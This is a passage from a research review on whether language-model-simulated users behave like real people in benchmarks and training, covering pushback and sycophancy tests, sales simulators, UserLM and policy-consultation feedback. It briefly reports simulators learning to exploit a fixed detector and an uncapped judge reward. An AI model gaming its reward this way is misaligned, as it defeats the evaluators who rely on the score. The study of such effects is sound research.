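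Checking facts is exactly what MINT wants from its tutor. It is a problem in tests of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give in to a user who disagrees. As Huang points out, a simulator like Luna puts pressure on a model mainly when the model is wrong, and a model that then changes its answer is right to do so. The test would hardly touch the case it exists for, a user who insists on a mistake. (Nor is it clear what a fact-checker should do when a question has no correct answer, as is often the case in policy.)

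### How firm the pushback result is

Huang is the study's only author, and language models did nearly all the labelling. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled challenges and endorsements, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a relative of Luna, labelled pushback and correctness. No human applied the study's own definitions. On 100 conversations, one alternative judge's labels also gave a negative stance gap, but another's gave a gap close to zero.

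The size of the gap also depends on where pushback begins. After 21.2% of challenges, Luna wrote that the assistant had misread the request, typically with a phrase like "I meant", compared with 5.7% for real users. Huang didn't count such messages as pushback, but Claude read 40 of them and found that about half insisted on the original request in other words. If a share $f$ of them is really pushback, the gap becomes

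$$D = 0.148f - 0.122,$$

which is −8 points for $f = 0.3$ and −5 points for $f = 0.5$. Counting all of them would make it slightly positive. The difference in how Luna and people respond to correctness doesn't depend on this choice, since it remains when all these messages count as disagreement. But Huang hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and when Claude Opus 5.5 judged correctness instead, real users responded to it too, with pushback rising from 14% to 27% after challenges. Luna's rose from 25% to 50%.

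The challenges and endorsements also came from different searches and differ in topic and date, so the assistant's stance may not be the only reason real users reacted differently to them. An experiment that randomly assigned the assistant to challenge or endorse people's claims would settle this.

### Two attempts to fix it

Huang first showed Luna three messages that real users had sent after similar challenges or endorsements, or, in a control condition, three random ones. Both sets lowered Luna's pushback rate to about 24%, closer to people's, but it still pushed back almost equally often after challenges and endorsements. The examples seem to have helped Luna imitate how users write, but not when they object.

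The other attempt was to instruct Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, Luna then pushed back 12 points more after challenges than after endorsements, close to the stance gap of 10 points for people. But the improvement came almost entirely from endorsements of false claims, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. Pushback after mistaken challenges hardly changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%.

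Luna corrected its own position less often but kept checking the assistant's facts. The prompt named the behaviour Huang was measuring, so Luna may have followed an instruction without any better grasp of what a user knows. Luna also chose not to reply in 13.1% of cases, up from 3.5%.

### Customers with money at stake

Few records of conversations show what users did afterward. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses 2,790 that do, in which an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service talked with parents seeking a partner for their adult child. The parents could lose interest at any time, and in 793 of the conversations the parent went on to pay.

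In the main experiment, Chen replayed 374 of the conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers. Claude received the parent's profile and the conversation so far, then wrote the next message. A language model then sorted the real and simulated messages into stages, from resisting the offer to deciding to buy. The stage just before deciding, called deliberating, includes asking about the price or wanting to think it over.

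After a sales pitch, 45.3% of the real messages and 75.2% of the simulated ones showed deliberation. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A pitch therefore raised deliberation by about 42 points among real customers and about 70 among simulated ones. This simulator reacts far too strongly to sales pitches, whereas Luna reacted too little to being contradicted. A sales agent trained with this simulator would learn to pitch more often than real customers' reactions justify. The comparison covers 161 messages after a pitch, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but all the messages come from one service and no human checked the labels.

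Chen puts most weight on another finding, that among customers who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding), simulated non-buyers scored 0.40 too high and simulated buyers only 0.09 too high. Chen concludes that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly but fails to reproduce those who will leave.

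But even a perfect simulator would do worse with non-buyers on this measure. Suppose that after the same pitch, half the parents write "Busy" and never buy, and the other half ask the price and do buy. Nothing in the conversation so far distinguishes the two groups, so a simulator given only that conversation can at best write each reply half the time. Its replies will then look too keen when Chen compares them with those of non-buyers and too reluctant when he compares them with those of buyers, even though it produces the two replies in the right proportions.

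The average over both groups is more informative, and it shows that the simulator was too keen by 0.24. Chen then added an instruction that it might be uninterested, impatient or curt. The average error shrank to −0.04, with +0.10 for non-buyers and −0.19 for buyers. Chen takes this to mean that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. A simulator with the right average would also produce this pattern if it couldn't tell which parents would later buy. Some of the remaining difference may be avoidable, if the conversations contain hints that an attentive reader would notice. Asking people to write the parents' next messages, as Ivey and colleagues did with WildChat, would show how much.

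The paper's title is also broader than its experiment. Chen compared messages only at points where the real customer had written something, so the results include no cases where the customer didn't reply. The evidence that simulators rarely leave a conversation comes instead from Ivey and colleagues.

### What a transcript cannot show

When a user stops writing, the transcript ends without showing why. The user may have found the answer, given up, switched to another chatbot or taken a break. By the labels of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the task was unresolved in 85.4% of the real WildChat conversations. Many of those users probably got what they needed and left without saying so, since few people would keep using a chatbot that failed that often. A simulator that copied the endings in these records would stop at the right moments, but an evaluator couldn't tell whether stopping meant the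 assistant had succeeded or failed.

Researchers also mostly have to infer what users wanted. The person with the pasta recipe may have been vegan all along, or may have remembered a vegan guest. Liu, Yun and colleagues had to reconstruct each user's task from the conversation, so their summaries leave out any wish the user never typed. The purchases in Chen's data are a rare outside check, but they don't show why the parents made them.

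Transcripts also reflect the assistant that users were talking to. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a customer who seems easily frustrated in a log. The assistant's unhelpful answers may have caused the frustration, and the same customer might have stayed calm with a better assistant. A simulator built to end up frustrated would then express anger even at an assistant that made no mistakes. The problem gets worse as the records age. More than half of the LMSYS conversations in the study by Liu, Zhang and Choi were with Vicuna-13B, a model from 2023, and people probably correct today's models less often and about different things.

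The records also leave out some users. WildChat contains only chats from people who agreed to share them, and LMSYS-Chat-1M attracts people who enjoy testing chatbots. Several of these studies used only English conversations. Liu, Yun and colleagues also required at least four user messages on a single task, although most WildChat conversations are shorter than that. This requirement excludes anyone who left because the first answer was useless.

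## Whether training or prompting makes simulated users more realistic

Simulated users might differ from real ones because the prompt describes users badly. Most simulators are also models that companies have trained to be helpful assistants, and that training may affect their behavior more than any prompt does. Or the simulator may have too little information about the person it plays, or have information that person lacks. Each problem calls for a different remedy, so attempts to build better simulators also test these explanations.

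### Telling the simulator more about the user

General advice on how to behave like a user has had mixed results. One such prompt moved success rates on τ-bench further from those with real users, and Huang's instructions only partly corrected Luna's pushback.

Telling the model what the user wants makes a clearer difference. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), language models played the user in recorded conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged how closely they resembled the real users. GPT-4o scored 0.55 out of 1 for similarity when it was given a description of the user's goal and manner. It did just as well with a topic of a few words, but scored only 0.16 with no information.

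Claude also played the user in a set of information-seeking conversations. The judge scored its chance of passing for the human at 62% when it had the full description. With only the topic, the score rose to 84%, but Claude's similarity to the real user fell slightly. Both percentages may be too high, because Claude was judging its own writing. A simulator apparently needs little information to sound human, but more to pursue a particular person's goals.

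In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) take that information from recorded conversations. Their system, Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE), turns a conversation into a list of numbers that represents how the user behaves and writes. A small language model turns the numbers into instructions for the simulator, which also receives eight examples from the training conversations. The system can create new users by sampling new lists of numbers.

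They tested it on τ-bench tasks for which Zhou and colleagues had recorded conversations with people. The agent succeeded in 61% of the 483 human conversations they used. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with simulated users and its rate with people. RealUserSim is an earlier method that extracts written profiles from real conversations.

| Model playing the customer | No persona | RealUserSim | CUE, sampled users |
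|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

Both kinds of persona made the Llama customer less accurate, but CUE nearly halved the error with Gemini. With GPT-5.4 Mini, there was little error left to reduce. CUE made all three models harder to tell from people, so a persona can make a customer sound more human while making the success rate less accurate.

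### Telling the simulator to know less

A prompt can give a model information more easily than it can take information away. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) studied this with reading tests, because a test has correct answers and the text contains most of what a pupil needs. The study used 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils used as the standard got 68.7% right on average.

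Balog and Bakken then asked six language models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and told them that the pupil might not always be right. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. Nearly every simulated pupil scored near the top, while the real pupils' scores varied widely. Random guessing got only 37.8% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the real pupils' than any model's was. More capable models tended to be further from the real pupils' spread.

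Their remedy was to restrict what the model could use. The model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, as a stand-in for a child's working memory, and then has to answer from those statements alone. This narrowed the gap with several models, which suggests that withholding information works better than asking a model to pretend it doesn't have it.

The method suits a reading test because the important information is in the text, where the researcher can remove it. Simulating a user who is bad at algebra is harder because the ability to do algebra is in the model itself. Luna's tendency to correct claims it was supposed to hold is a similar problem.

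Simulated users also make up information they weren't given. In *ToolSandbox* (2024), a simulated user who only wanted to postpone a reminder made up the reminder's content when the assistant asked about it. The paper adds a list of what the user does and doesn't know to the prompt, along with a sample conversation, and reports that such errors are much more frequent without them. *KnowSim* (2026) points out that a fixed list is limited because it doesn't change as the user learns from the conversation.

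### Training on the user's side of the conversation

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested the idea that assistant training makes simulated users less realistic. They built UserLM-8b by training the base version of Llama 3 8B, which Meta had not yet trained as an assistant, to write the user's messages in 343,951 WildChat conversations. The model learned to write the first message from GPT-4o's summary of what the user wanted, and each later message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

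The comparison model was GPT-4o, with a carefully chosen prompt telling it to be brief, spread information over several messages and make occasional typing errors.

| Measure (%) | People | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 94.0 | 74.4 | 94.6 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 1.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 90.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 |
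| Accuracy in ending conversations (F1 score) | – | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Stays in the user's role | – | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | – | 71.0 | 94.7 |

To test whether a simulated user stays in its role, the user was first made to ask a multiple-choice question, such as the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved. The assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer instead. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered in about six cases out of ten. A user who wants an answer has to keep asking for it rather than help as an assistant should.

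The most direct evidence about assistant training comes from Naous, Laban and colleagues, who trained the base and assistant versions of Llama on the same conversations. The assistant version predicted real users' messages less well. The larger assistant was also a worse starting point than the smaller one, with a perplexity of 27.3 compared with 18.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model would have to choose from.

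Their abstract makes the stronger claim that better assistants yield worse simulators, but the evidence for it is thinner. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three of the six measures in the published table and worse on the other three. A safer conclusion is that a better assistant is not necessarily a better simulator, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench.

### Why scores fell with UserLM

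Naous, Laban and colleagues then had UserLM present 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o, using the set-up of the snowball conversations. GPT-4o scored 57.4% with UserLM as the user and 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user itself. They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people took part, so there is no score with real users to compare either figure with.

UserLM itself may have caused some of the drop. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added demands that weren't in the task at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. One such demand was to avoid Python's built-in functions for finding a minimum or maximum. Real users add requirements too, but how often they would have done so here is unknown.

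UserLM did badly on τ-bench, where there is a human score for comparison. Kantharuban and Mueller report that the agent's success rate with UserLM was 39 points off its rate with people, which was 61%. The rate with UserLM must have been about 22%, because a rate of 100% would have left no failures, and they analysed many. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size with an ordinary prompt, was off by 21 points.

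The share of failures caused by the user also differed from the human share, by 54 percentage points with UserLM and by 14 with the prompted Llama. UserLM was trained on short summaries of what people wanted, and it probably lost track of the detailed instructions that τ-bench gives its customers. An agent can fail because the simulated user leaves out a request, so a low score with a realistic-sounding user may not match the score the agent would get with real people.

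### Rewards for staying on task

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this in a successor, UserLM-2.0. They first trained a model on real users' messages, as before. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model holds many conversations and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times \left(r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{ending}}\right).$$

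The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise, so any of these faults makes the whole reward 0. The task term is the share of the task's details that the simulator conveys. The simulator gets a vaguer description of the task than the judge does, so it can't earn this reward by paraphrasing a list of details. The ending term rewards stopping once all the details have come up and penalises stopping earlier.

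To make simulated messages more natural, Gul and colleagues trained a small detector to distinguish them from real users' messages, and rewarded the simulator when the detector mistook its messages for real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps, which was essential because a simulator trained against a fixed detector learned within 75 steps to exploit it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

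A conversation counted as usable only if it ended properly, had none of the quality faults, conveyed at least 80% of the task and fooled at least one of three detectors.

| User | Share of task conveyed (%) | Fools a detector (%) | Usable conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B, best earlier simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
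| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| People | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 is a big improvement, so a simulator can get better at staying on task without sounding like an assistant. It still does poorly on complicated requests. When the task had seven details to convey, 13% of its conversations were usable, compared with 82% of people's. It also needed a median of 59 words per detail, compared with 34 for people.

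The naturalness result is weaker than it looks, because a simulator has to fool only one of three detectors. The strictest test used a detector trained specifically on the simulator being tested. On average, it gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9.4% chance of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning, while real conversations got 96.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore made the simulator easier for this detector to recognise, even though a commercial AI detector rated it as more human than before.

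### Training against a judge

The reward for naturalness can come from a detector trained on thousands of examples of what real users write, or from a language model asked which of two texts a person wrote. When Gul and colleagues tried the second method, it backfired: the simulator fooled at least one detector in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 42.0% when it had no reward for naturalness.

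Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had more success with a similar idea. Their judge sees a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is), which becomes the reward

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

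The cap at 5 means the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the actual human. In early trials without the cap, the simulator learned to exploit the judge this way.

They then showed 360 people two replies, one from the real user and one simulated, and asked which the real user had written. If people couldn't tell, they would choose the simulated one half the time.

| Training | Chosen as human in chatbot conversations (%) | Chosen as human on Reddit (%) |
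|---|---|---|
| Real users' messages only | 49 | 41 |
| Plus reward for similar content | 50 | 52 |
| Plus reward from the judge | 57 | 50 |

In chatbot conversations, training on real messages was already enough for the simulator to pass as human. Adding the judge raised its score to 57%, which means people found its replies slightly more human than the real ones, while a perfect copy would score 50%. On Reddit, the judge raised the simulator's score to 50%, but so did the reward for similar content.

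This result may differ from Gul and colleagues' because Wang, Zhang and colleagues judged single replies and gave the judge the user's history. Who did the testing may also matter, because people read a few texts and go by impression, while a trained detector can pick up small regularities over thousands of conversations. The detector may therefore still identify a simulator that fools people.

### Customers who pass as human

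*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts and got a more striking result. Its data come from a mobile app on which customers talk with businesses, and the outcome it studies is whether the customer leaves contact details. Annotators read two conversations with the same customer profile, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the customer. These models were recognizable because their messages were neatly structured, lacked human imperfections, gave too much information at once and were too cooperative.

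Training on real customers' messages lowered the annotators' accuracy to 61.8%, and the full TRACER method lowered it to 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. In TRACER's training, Claude rated how interested the real customer was at each point, and the simulator was rewarded for ending with the same level of interest and for reaching it by a similar path. The training did not include a judge of how human the simulator seemed.

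This second stage had an even larger effect on what the simulated customers did. In the test set, 51.2% of the real customers left contact details. The simulator trained only on messages did so in 12.2% of conversations, although annotators often took it for a person. TRACER did so in 50.5%. If Chen, Pan and colleagues had tested only whether the message-trained simulator passed as human, it would have seemed fairly good, and they would have missed how rarely it left contact details.

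In a further check, people role-played the customer with seven different assistants. Ranking the assistants by conversion rate gave nearly the same order with these people as with TRACER (rank correlation 0.96). This is encouraging for a company with thousands of its own customer conversations to train on, but it doesn't help someone who wants to simulate users of a product that has no such conversations yet.

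### Why MINT's annotators saw so little difference

In MINT, annotators rarely found GPT-4's comments less human-like than people's, which seems inconsistent with the 98% accuracy in Chen, Pan and colleagues' study. But MINT's annotators compared single comments and could call a tie, as they did in 70% of cases. Chen, Pan and colleagues' annotators had to choose, and they saw whole conversations, in which eight helpful, well-organised messages in a row can look more suspicious than one would alone.

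The human texts also differed. The writers in MINT were paid to comment on a model's work, a task close to GPT-4's, whereas the customers in *TRACER* had no reason to be thorough.

How human GPT-4o seems as a simulated user depends on the test. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Claude judged it about as human as the real users of a chatbot website, with a score of 49.9%, where 50% would mean no preference. But the AI detector used by Naous, Laban and colleagues rated GPT-4o's messages as almost certainly machine-written. Hathidara and colleagues also had four models judge GPT-4o, and its similarity score ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, with the highest score coming from GPT-4o itself.

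### Opinions that users keep to themselves

A benchmark might also use a simulator to rate the assistant. The simulator would then need to give low ratings when a person would be dissatisfied, but people often don't say when they are. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found criticism in 14.2% of the WildChat messages they labelled and praise in 1.3%. In one of their examples, an assistant misunderstands a request about a browser extension, and the user only writes "try something different", which reveals little about how bad the answer was.

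They therefore trained simulators to write a private note before each message, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a reaction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example notes for real conversations, so the simulators learned from its guesses about what users were thinking.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues checked whether the ratings matched real opinions using the 909 conversations from SimulatorArena, which people had already rated. The table shows rank correlations with the human ratings for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

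| Model | Prompted | Trained with private notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training helped, though the difference for the largest model isn't statistically significant. Nearly all the improvement was in document writing. In mathematics tutoring, the prompted models were about as good as the trained ones. A correlation of 0.4 leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Dou and colleagues' correlations of over 0.8 were for averages over many conversations, which are easier to predict.

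Gemini with an ordinary prompt was better than the trained simulators at criticising the assistant when real users did. It scored 79 on this measure, compared with 69 to 73 for the simulators with private notes. Gemini had also labelled the real reactions and judged the simulated ones, which may have helped it. Still, a large model with a prompt can be better at some parts of the user's role than a small one trained for it.

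### Whether better simulators produce better assistants

Companies also use simulated users to train assistants, so simulators can be tested by comparing the assistants trained with them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

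The assistant trained with a prompted simulator won 50.6% of the time against the untrained original, so people noticed no benefit from the training. The assistant trained with a simulator based on real users' messages won 58.1% of the time against the original and 57.3% against the other trained assistant. These margins are modest, but they come from people's judgments rather than a model's predictions of what people like.

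Suh and colleagues tested more simulator variants on WildBench, a benchmark in which language models grade responses to real users' requests. An assistant trained with the plain prompted simulator beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. This win rate rose to 59.9% when each conversation started with a real user's first message, to 61.3% when the simulator used personas instead, and to 68.4% when the simulator was trained on real messages. Using a larger model raised the trained simulator's result to 75.0% but brought no significant gain for the prompted one. The lack of gain suggests that the prompt was not the main problem, since a more capable model should have made better use of it.

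SFTUser-14B, the simulator that did so well here, produced usable conversations only 14.1% of the time in Gul and colleagues' test. A simulator can evidently be too unreliable for a benchmark and still be good for training, perhaps because an assistant also learns something from confused users.

In mathematics and programming, MINT's main subjects, the choice between the plain prompted simulator and the trained one made no significant difference to what an assistant learned. Suh and colleagues suspect that success on such tasks depends mostly on solving the problem and little on dealing with the user. An assistant's benchmark score can still depend on which simulator is used, as it did in the tests with UserLM.

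### Passing as human without covering the range

Training simulated users on real conversations has closed much of the gap in style between them and real people, which suggests that the gap came mainly from training the models to be assistants. Simulated users still have difficulty conveying complicated tasks and matching people's opinions of the assistant. Missing information probably explains part of the remaining gap, because training cannot supply what a user wanted but never expressed.

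Even a simulator that passes as human may not cover the range of things real users do. In one of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' examples, the real user changed the subject, while every simulator they show, including the one trained with the judge, stayed with the assistant's last answer. The trained simulator asked a plausible question that a reader could easily take for a human's. If it always stays on the subject, it could pass as human every time, but an evaluator would never find out how the assistant handles a change of topic.

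Kantharuban and Mueller measured how closely simulated users resemble real people and how much of the variety among real people they cover. They used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with people from 75 countries, and mapped 5,284 human conversations and as many simulated ones so that similar writing styles were close together. Of CUE's conversations, 81% had a human one nearby, more than for any other method. But only 69% of the human conversations had a CUE conversation nearby, compared with 78% for UserLM. These figures cover only how people write, not what they object to or when they give up.

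## Why feedback on policy-making is harder to simulate

MINT's warning about policy-making is a single sentence in an appendix on limitations. Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4 "might not cover all the possible responses" of real users and may not suitably simulate every aspect of human feedback, particularly in tasks that involve "nuanced judgments of human values". They give policy-making in brackets as an example. MINT offers no evidence or argument for either claim.

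MINT's tasks all have a known correct solution, so they could not have tested the warning. It is therefore a plausible guess, and the reasons for believing it have to come from other work.

### Helpful to whom?

MINT's annotators had to judge whether a comment would help the model succeed at its task. This works for a cubic equation, because everyone who asks for the product of the roots wants the same number. If two comments contradict each other about whether to change a sign, at least one is wrong.

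Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* that a society with many different groups has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a policy can't be meaningfully correct or false. If they are right, two well-informed people can give opposite comments on the same draft without either making a mistake. For example, one might want a road charge to exempt delivery vans, and the other might not. A model that adds the exemption would help shopkeepers but disappoint people who live on a busy street. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's feedback is as helpful as human feedback, but a similar claim about feedback on a policy would have to specify whom it helps.

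Disagreement of this kind is common. US federal agencies publish draft rules for public comment. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used language models to extract and compare the claims in them. When two commenters addressed the same point, they took opposite sides in 25% of cases and the same side in the rest. Concerns also varied by group. Costs were the main concern in 63% of industry's input and legal questions in 67% of law firms', while labor unions wrote most often about safety (39%).

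When agencies added a new provision to a rule, they took wording directly from 26% of the comments that Spangher and colleagues had matched to it. But a benchmark that replaced the missing ground truth with adoption, counting a comment as helpful if the agency adopted it, would measure how well comments persuade an agency, which has priorities of its own. A comment from people whose interests the agency had decided to sacrifice would always count as unhelpful.

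### A draft road-charging policy

In an invented example, a city council has a language model draft a policy that charges drivers to enter the city centre. Each resident has one main objection to the draft. A simulator writes objections as if it were a resident, but they cover only a narrow range.

| Main objection | Real residents (%) | Simulated residents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to poorer drivers | 40 | 70 |
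| Air quality | 25 | 25 |
| Deliveries | 20 | 5 |
| Disabled access | 15 | 0 |

The total variation distance between the two columns is

$$\frac{|0.40-0.70| + |0.25-0.25| + |0.20-0.05| + |0.15-0|}{2} = 0.30.$$

If the council asks ten residents at random, the chance that at least one of them raises disabled access is

$$1 - 0.85^{10} \approx 0.80.$$

With the simulator, the chance is zero no matter how many times the council runs it. The problem is milder for deliveries. There is an 89% chance that at least one of ten residents would mention them, and the simulator would need 44 runs to reach the same probability.

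The distance alone doesn't show whether an objection is rare or missing. A simulator with shares of 70, 5, 10 and 15% would also be 0.30 away from the residents but would raise disabled access as often as they do.

A summary can also hide the gap. The most common objection is the same in both columns, so a council that reads only that objection would give poorer drivers a discount and think it had dealt with the main problem. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) raises a related worry about summaries of real consultations. It cites evidence that language models summarise frequent points well but tend to miss unusual ones, and an unusual comment may come from the few people whom a policy would seriously harm.

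The wrong mix of objections can also change a benchmark's verdict on the evaluated model. Suppose the model responds to the comments by exempting delivery vans. Support for the draft rises by 30 points among residents who objected because of deliveries, falls by 20 points among those concerned about air quality, and doesn't change among the others. Weighted by the real shares, overall support changes by

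$$0.20 \times 30 - 0.25 \times 20 = +1 \text{ point}.$$

With the simulated shares, the change is $0.05 \times 30 - 0.25 \times 20 = -3.5$ points. The same revision would count as a small improvement with real residents but a decline with simulated ones. Even the figure for real residents depends on weighting everyone equally, which someone who puts the most vulnerable first might reject.

### How narrow the range is in practice

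Spangher and colleagues asked five language models how 558 real draft rules should change, and compared the answers with the public's comments. Without extra help, the models produced claims of which 18% to 30% matched something a member of the public had said. A low match isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may have a good idea that nobody else had. The kinds of claims are more revealing. These are the figures for GPT-5 mini:

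| Share of claims that… | Public (%) | GPT-5 mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| recommend modifying the draft | 43.8 | 85.9 |
| oppose it outright | 30.4 | 5.1 |
| are about procedure | 15.7 | 60.3 |
| appeal to values | 26.6 | 4.5 |
| draw on experience | 5.8 | 0.8 |

The model may have opposed rules less often than the public partly because it was asked how a rule should change, while the public could simply reject it. This doesn't explain as well why the model so rarely appealed to values. Someone who drafted a rule using only the model's comments would read a great deal about reporting deadlines and very little about whether the rule was fair.

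### When there is no mistake to correct

Luna, the main simulator in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, objected mostly to errors, which is of little use when a dispute is about priorities. The road-charging draft might state correctly that traffic will fall by 12% and that a carer who drives in every working day will pay £100 a month. Residents can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the policy is worth it. A simulator that looks for errors would find none, so it would have to approve the draft or object based on priorities that nobody had given it. This extrapolates from Luna's behaviour in ordinary conversations, and some other simulators reacted more like people.

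The models in *DOCKET* took sides, but agreed with some groups more than others. Where GPT-5 mini and a public commenter addressed the same point, the model agreed with 65% of the claims from government bodies and 48% of those from labor unions. Without extra help, four of the five models agreed least with unions. Spangher and colleagues note that unions' positions are also unpopular with other commenters, but say that the models sided against them even more. In 18% of cases, the models argued both sides of the same point, which doesn't help whoever is drafting the rule judge which side matters more.

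People also show their priorities by what they ignore. Human commenters addressed 46% of the provisions in a draft and concentrated on a few of them, while the models spread their comments fairly evenly over 78% to 99%. If 200 residents all write about one paragraph of the road-charging policy, the council learns where the trouble is, but it learns much less from a simulator that comments on every paragraph.

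Spangher and colleagues suspect that the formal language of a draft rule leads a model to write like the lawyers and officials who produce such texts, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the model should do this less when the draft is in plain language, which would be easy to check.

### Local knowledge and a say in the decision

People affected by a policy often know things that policymakers don't. A wheelchair user may know that the lift at the park-and-ride station has been broken since spring, which leaves them no alternative to driving. A simulator could raise access as a possible concern, but it couldn't report the broken lift unless it had access to text that mentioned it. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) raises the related problem that a model goes on reflecting the attitudes of the time when it was trained.

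They regard that as a practical obstacle, which better technology might remove. Their main objection would remain even if a model predicted people's answers perfectly. People who take part in research or development can withhold information, express discontent or drop out. Replacing them with simulated participants removes these powers and leaves control with the developers. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), a study of language models as participants in qualitative research, likewise argues that the models displace the voices of the communities they imitate.

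Lazar and Manuali make a similar case about democratic decisions. They argue that even if an AI representative predicted its owner's political judgments well, the owner would not have taken part or had a chance to change their mind by talking with people who disagree. Those who lose also have less reason to accept the result if they can't see how it came about. Participants interviewed for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) similarly felt heard when they could express themselves and see how the process used their contributions.

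English law treats consultation in much the same way. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC* (2014), a case about a London council, the UK Supreme Court said a consultation should be fair because this leads to better decisions, by giving the council relevant information and testing it properly, spares people a sense of injustice, and reflects the democratic principle. According to the court's press summary, Lord Reed held that the law in this case was meant to ensure public participation, for which people needed an outline of the realistic alternatives. A simulated comment can improve the decision if it contains a good point. But even if the simulator is given the same outline, its comment can't spare residents a sense of injustice or serve the democratic principle, because no resident has taken part.

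How much this matters for a benchmark is open to dispute. The argument from rights applies mainly to real consultations, because nobody loses a vote or a hearing when a laboratory tests a model with simulated comments on an invented policy. Agnew and colleagues would object that the public also has a stake in how companies develop AI, which includes how they test it. The argument from local knowledge applies to both real consultations and benchmarks, since a benchmark that leaves out the broken lift can't show whether a model would do anything about it.

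### Checking the factual parts

Much policy work is factual, so these arguments apply to only part of it. Someone has to check whether the revenue forecast adds up, whether the council has the legal power to impose the charge, and whether two paragraphs contradict each other. In *DOCKET*, only about a third of the public's claims appealed to values or experience. The rest were about costs, procedure, technical details and the like, though not all of these have a clear answer.

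GPT-4's role in MINT carries over fairly well to such checks. A benchmark could plant a wrong sum or a false legal reference in a draft and measure whether comments help a model correct it. "Helpful" would then mean the same as it does in mathematics.

Deciding which facts matter is harder. A £5 charge on 20 days a month costs £100, which is 5% of a monthly take-home income of £2,000 and 2% of one of £5,000. By that measure, the charge burdens poorer drivers more. But if most poor residents take the bus, the poor as a group may pay less than the rich. Both calculations can be correct, and a simulator could check them without settling whether the charge is fair.

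### People are inconsistent too

A resident may change their mind about the charge within a week, and two people with the same interests may comment differently. So, as on τ-bench, the fair standard for a simulator is how closely one group of people matches another. In the road-charging example, the main objections of two random groups of 100 residents would differ by a total variation distance of about 0.09 on average, through chance alone. The simulator's distance from the residents is 0.30, so chance can't account for most of it.

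Random inconsistency also does less harm than a consistent bias. Lazar and Manuali argue that the biases of many human readers are likely to cancel out, whereas one model can apply the same bias to vast numbers of cases. They add that people can be held accountable for their mistakes.

One reason Wang and colleagues gave for using GPT-4 was that human commentators apply inconsistent standards. In mathematics, variation between commentators is partly noise, and removing it improves a benchmark, but a policy benchmark would need to measure some of that variation because the evaluated model is supposed to handle disagreement. A single simulator that always gave the same comment would make the scores reproducible by removing that disagreement.

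### Simulating several stakeholders

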